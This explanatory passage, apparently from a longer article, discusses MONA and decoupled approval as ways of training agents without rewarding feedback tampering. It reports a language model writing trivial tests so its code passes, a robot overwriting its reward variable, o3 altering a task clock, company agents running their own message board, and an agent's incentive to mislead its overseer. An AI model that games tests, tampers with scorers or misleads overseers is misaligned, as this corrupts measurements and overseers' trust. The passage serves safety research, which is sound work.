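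A model can also do better work while getting a lower measured score. In another experiment, a language model wrote ten tests for a programming task and then a program to pass them. Under ordinary training, it learned to write trivial tests. For a sorting task, it repeated one test with a list that was already in order, and its program returned the list unchanged. MONA gave the model no credit in the test-writing step for making the tests easier to pass. The model trained with MONA scored lower on its own tests than the ordinarily trained model did, but higher on a separate set that it had not written.

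Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, because they expected developers to notice and correct most cheating. That advice looks less safe after 2026, when OpenAI's staff saw a message board run by the company's agents and did not understand its significance.

MONA does not help when an attack takes only one step. The cleaning robot's overwriting line takes effect immediately, so if the variable it changes supplied that step's reward, MONA would reinforce the line just as ordinary training does. A coding agent that submits a whole program in one step could also include a complete attack in it. Designers can divide the work into steps small enough for the overseer to judge, but someone then has to judge many more steps. Decoupled approval handles the robot's line better because the supervisor usually scores a different line from the one the robot runs.

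### Training without obedience

With either method, an agent can know how to tamper with its feedback, and even try it, without training making the tampering more likely. Both methods change the training update, so a designer can apply them to an ordinary neural network without knowing what goal, if any, the network has learned. Current-function optimisation, by contrast, works for an agent that plans by a rule it can read.

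These methods depend on the person or model that gives approval. Decoupling cancels a distortion that affects all answers equally, but it cannot correct a supervisor who sincerely prefers flattery to good work. Farquhar and colleagues note that a MONA agent still has a reason to mislead its overseer about its current step. The experiments that worked best used an almost ideal overseer, so they provide little evidence of how much bad approval these methods can tolerate.

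Both methods also leave the agent able to reach the scorer. The agents in REALab could still move the blocks after training, and an agent with another reason to move them would have succeeded. A language model may have acquired such a reason in earlier training, and Farquhar and colleagues warn that a model with an established character might pursue cheats that MONA does not reward. Neither method would protect a test of a finished agent. o3 was not being trained when it altered the clock in METR's task, so only a barrier could have kept the recorded time accurate.

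These methods therefore do not depend on the agent's cooperation in training, but they do not close the route to tampering. They work best behind a barrier that keeps tampering rare from the start. In the two-action example, decoupled training could remove a self-aggrandising habit that initially occurred in 5 percent of steps, but would strengthen one that initially occurred in 20 percent.
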